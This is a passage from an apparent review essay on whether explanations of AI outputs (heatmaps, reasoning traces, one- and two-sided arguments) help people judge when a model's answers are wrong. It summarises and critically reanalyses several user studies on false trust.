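A reader may also see that an explanation is bad and accept the answer anyway. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Most saw a model's guess first, and some also saw a heatmap. The guess always came from the same model, but the heatmap came from that model, from a second model that had learned to rely on the background, or from a random process that highlighted areas near the picture's edge.

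Afterwards, participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were. The averages were 5.37 out of 7 for the genuine heatmaps, 5.05 for those from the second model and 4.71 for the random ones. Chu and colleagues measured trust separately, by how close a person's guess was to the model's. None of the heatmaps changed trust significantly compared with showing the model's guess alone. The confidence interval is still consistent with a moderate effect, in which random heatmaps moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's.

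The heatmaps didn't significantly improve people's guesses either. The average error was 8.4 years with the model's guess alone and 8.0 with the genuine heatmap. It was also 8.0 when the researchers replaced the heatmap with a picture and a name, Pat, for the model.

Some participants noticed the faults. One wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising faces but that the ages sounded mostly right, "so i sort of went with it". Accepting the guesses was sensible, because the faulty heatmaps were unrelated to them. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would overlook a heatmap that did reveal an error.

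### Arguments about exam answers

Written explanations can argue for an answer as well as point to evidence. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such explanations affect people who could follow the arguments but probably couldn't solve the problems. High-school graduates judged the language model DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

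Five groups of 25 people took part. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace instead. For the fourth group, another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an argument that the answer was right. For the fifth, it wrote arguments both for and against the answer. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Rated helpful |
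|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust and make people accept answers whether right or wrong. Their figures don't support this for traces. False trust was highest in the group with no explanation. Traces increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they apparently helped people tell the two apart. The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since it increased acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4.

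People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only type of explanation that helped with both right and wrong answers, but summaries also helped with both, by smaller margins. Full traces led to the same overall accuracy as two-sided arguments, 60.4%. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with both sides (p = 0.017). The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with no explanation than with both sides (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain statistically significant after a correction for the 15 comparisons in the analysis, so the study is weak evidence for two-sided arguments, although the idea is promising.

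V3's objections also don't explain how R1 reached its answer. V3 wrote objections to every answer, including the right ones. When R1 had solved an integral correctly, for example, V3 warned that a sign error would have led to a different option. Readers therefore can't tell whether an answer is right from the mere presence of objections, and have to judge how good the objections are.

### Why a helpful explanation can hide an error

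Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants rated the one-sided argument highest, although V3 had written it without seeing R1's reasoning. They gave the lowest ratings to the trace, which R1 had written before answering.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Palod and colleagues suggest that when a trace resembles an expert's working, people conclude that the answer must be right.

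We can calculate from these figures that people rejected about 16% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and 78% when they didn't. But they also rejected about 11% of right answers in the first case and 47% in the second, so much of the difference comes from a general reluctance to accept answers with unhelpful traces. This reluctance helped because about 56% of those answers were wrong, compared with 45% of the others.

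The direction of causation is also unclear. Participants judged the answer before rating the explanation, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. The pattern also did not hold for explanations that gave arguments for and against. With those, people were correct 64.0% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they didn't.

### Planted flaws and unread clues

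In the exam study, nobody checked whether the explanations of wrong answers contained a flaw that a reader could have found. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted such flaws themselves. They started with sound written reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, then removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one version and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

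Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. Park and colleagues varied the final verdict separately from the reasoning, so these figures measure how well people detect bad reasoning, not wrong answers.

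A program can detect a signal that people might not notice, as with the classifier that found wrong reasoning steps from attribution graphs. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) reports a signal of this kind in ordinary text. DeepSeek R1 labelled film reviews, news articles and short descriptions, and explained each label. Patil used a simple word-based classifier to decide which words in the input counted for or against a label. Explanations of wrong labels mentioned more of the words that counted against the label than explanations of correct labels did.

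Part of this pattern may come from the method. Patil describes scoring the words relative to the simple classifier's label. If that classifier is right and R1 is wrong, an explanation supporting R1's label will mention words that count against the classifier's label. The study might then be measuring disagreement between two models. Patil did not test any readers, and a reader who saw only R1's explanation would find words that seemed to support its label.

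### Explanations that people can check

Other studies have found that explanations do help people catch errors, generally in tasks where people can check the explanation against material in front of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, which usually contain all the information needed to answer them. Shown only the model's prediction, participants agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from 27.5% of its errors. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Expert explanations helped less, at 68.3% and 36.2%.

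*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports that people could reliably tell right from wrong answers to questions about documents by looking at the model's visual explanations, and could often recover the right answer from the explanation alone. These explanations are easier to check than a heatmap on a photo of a bird, because a person who can read the document can usually see whether the marked passage answers the question.

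*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people did not rely on wrong answers more with explanations than without them. Participants often used the linked evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI used its explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more.
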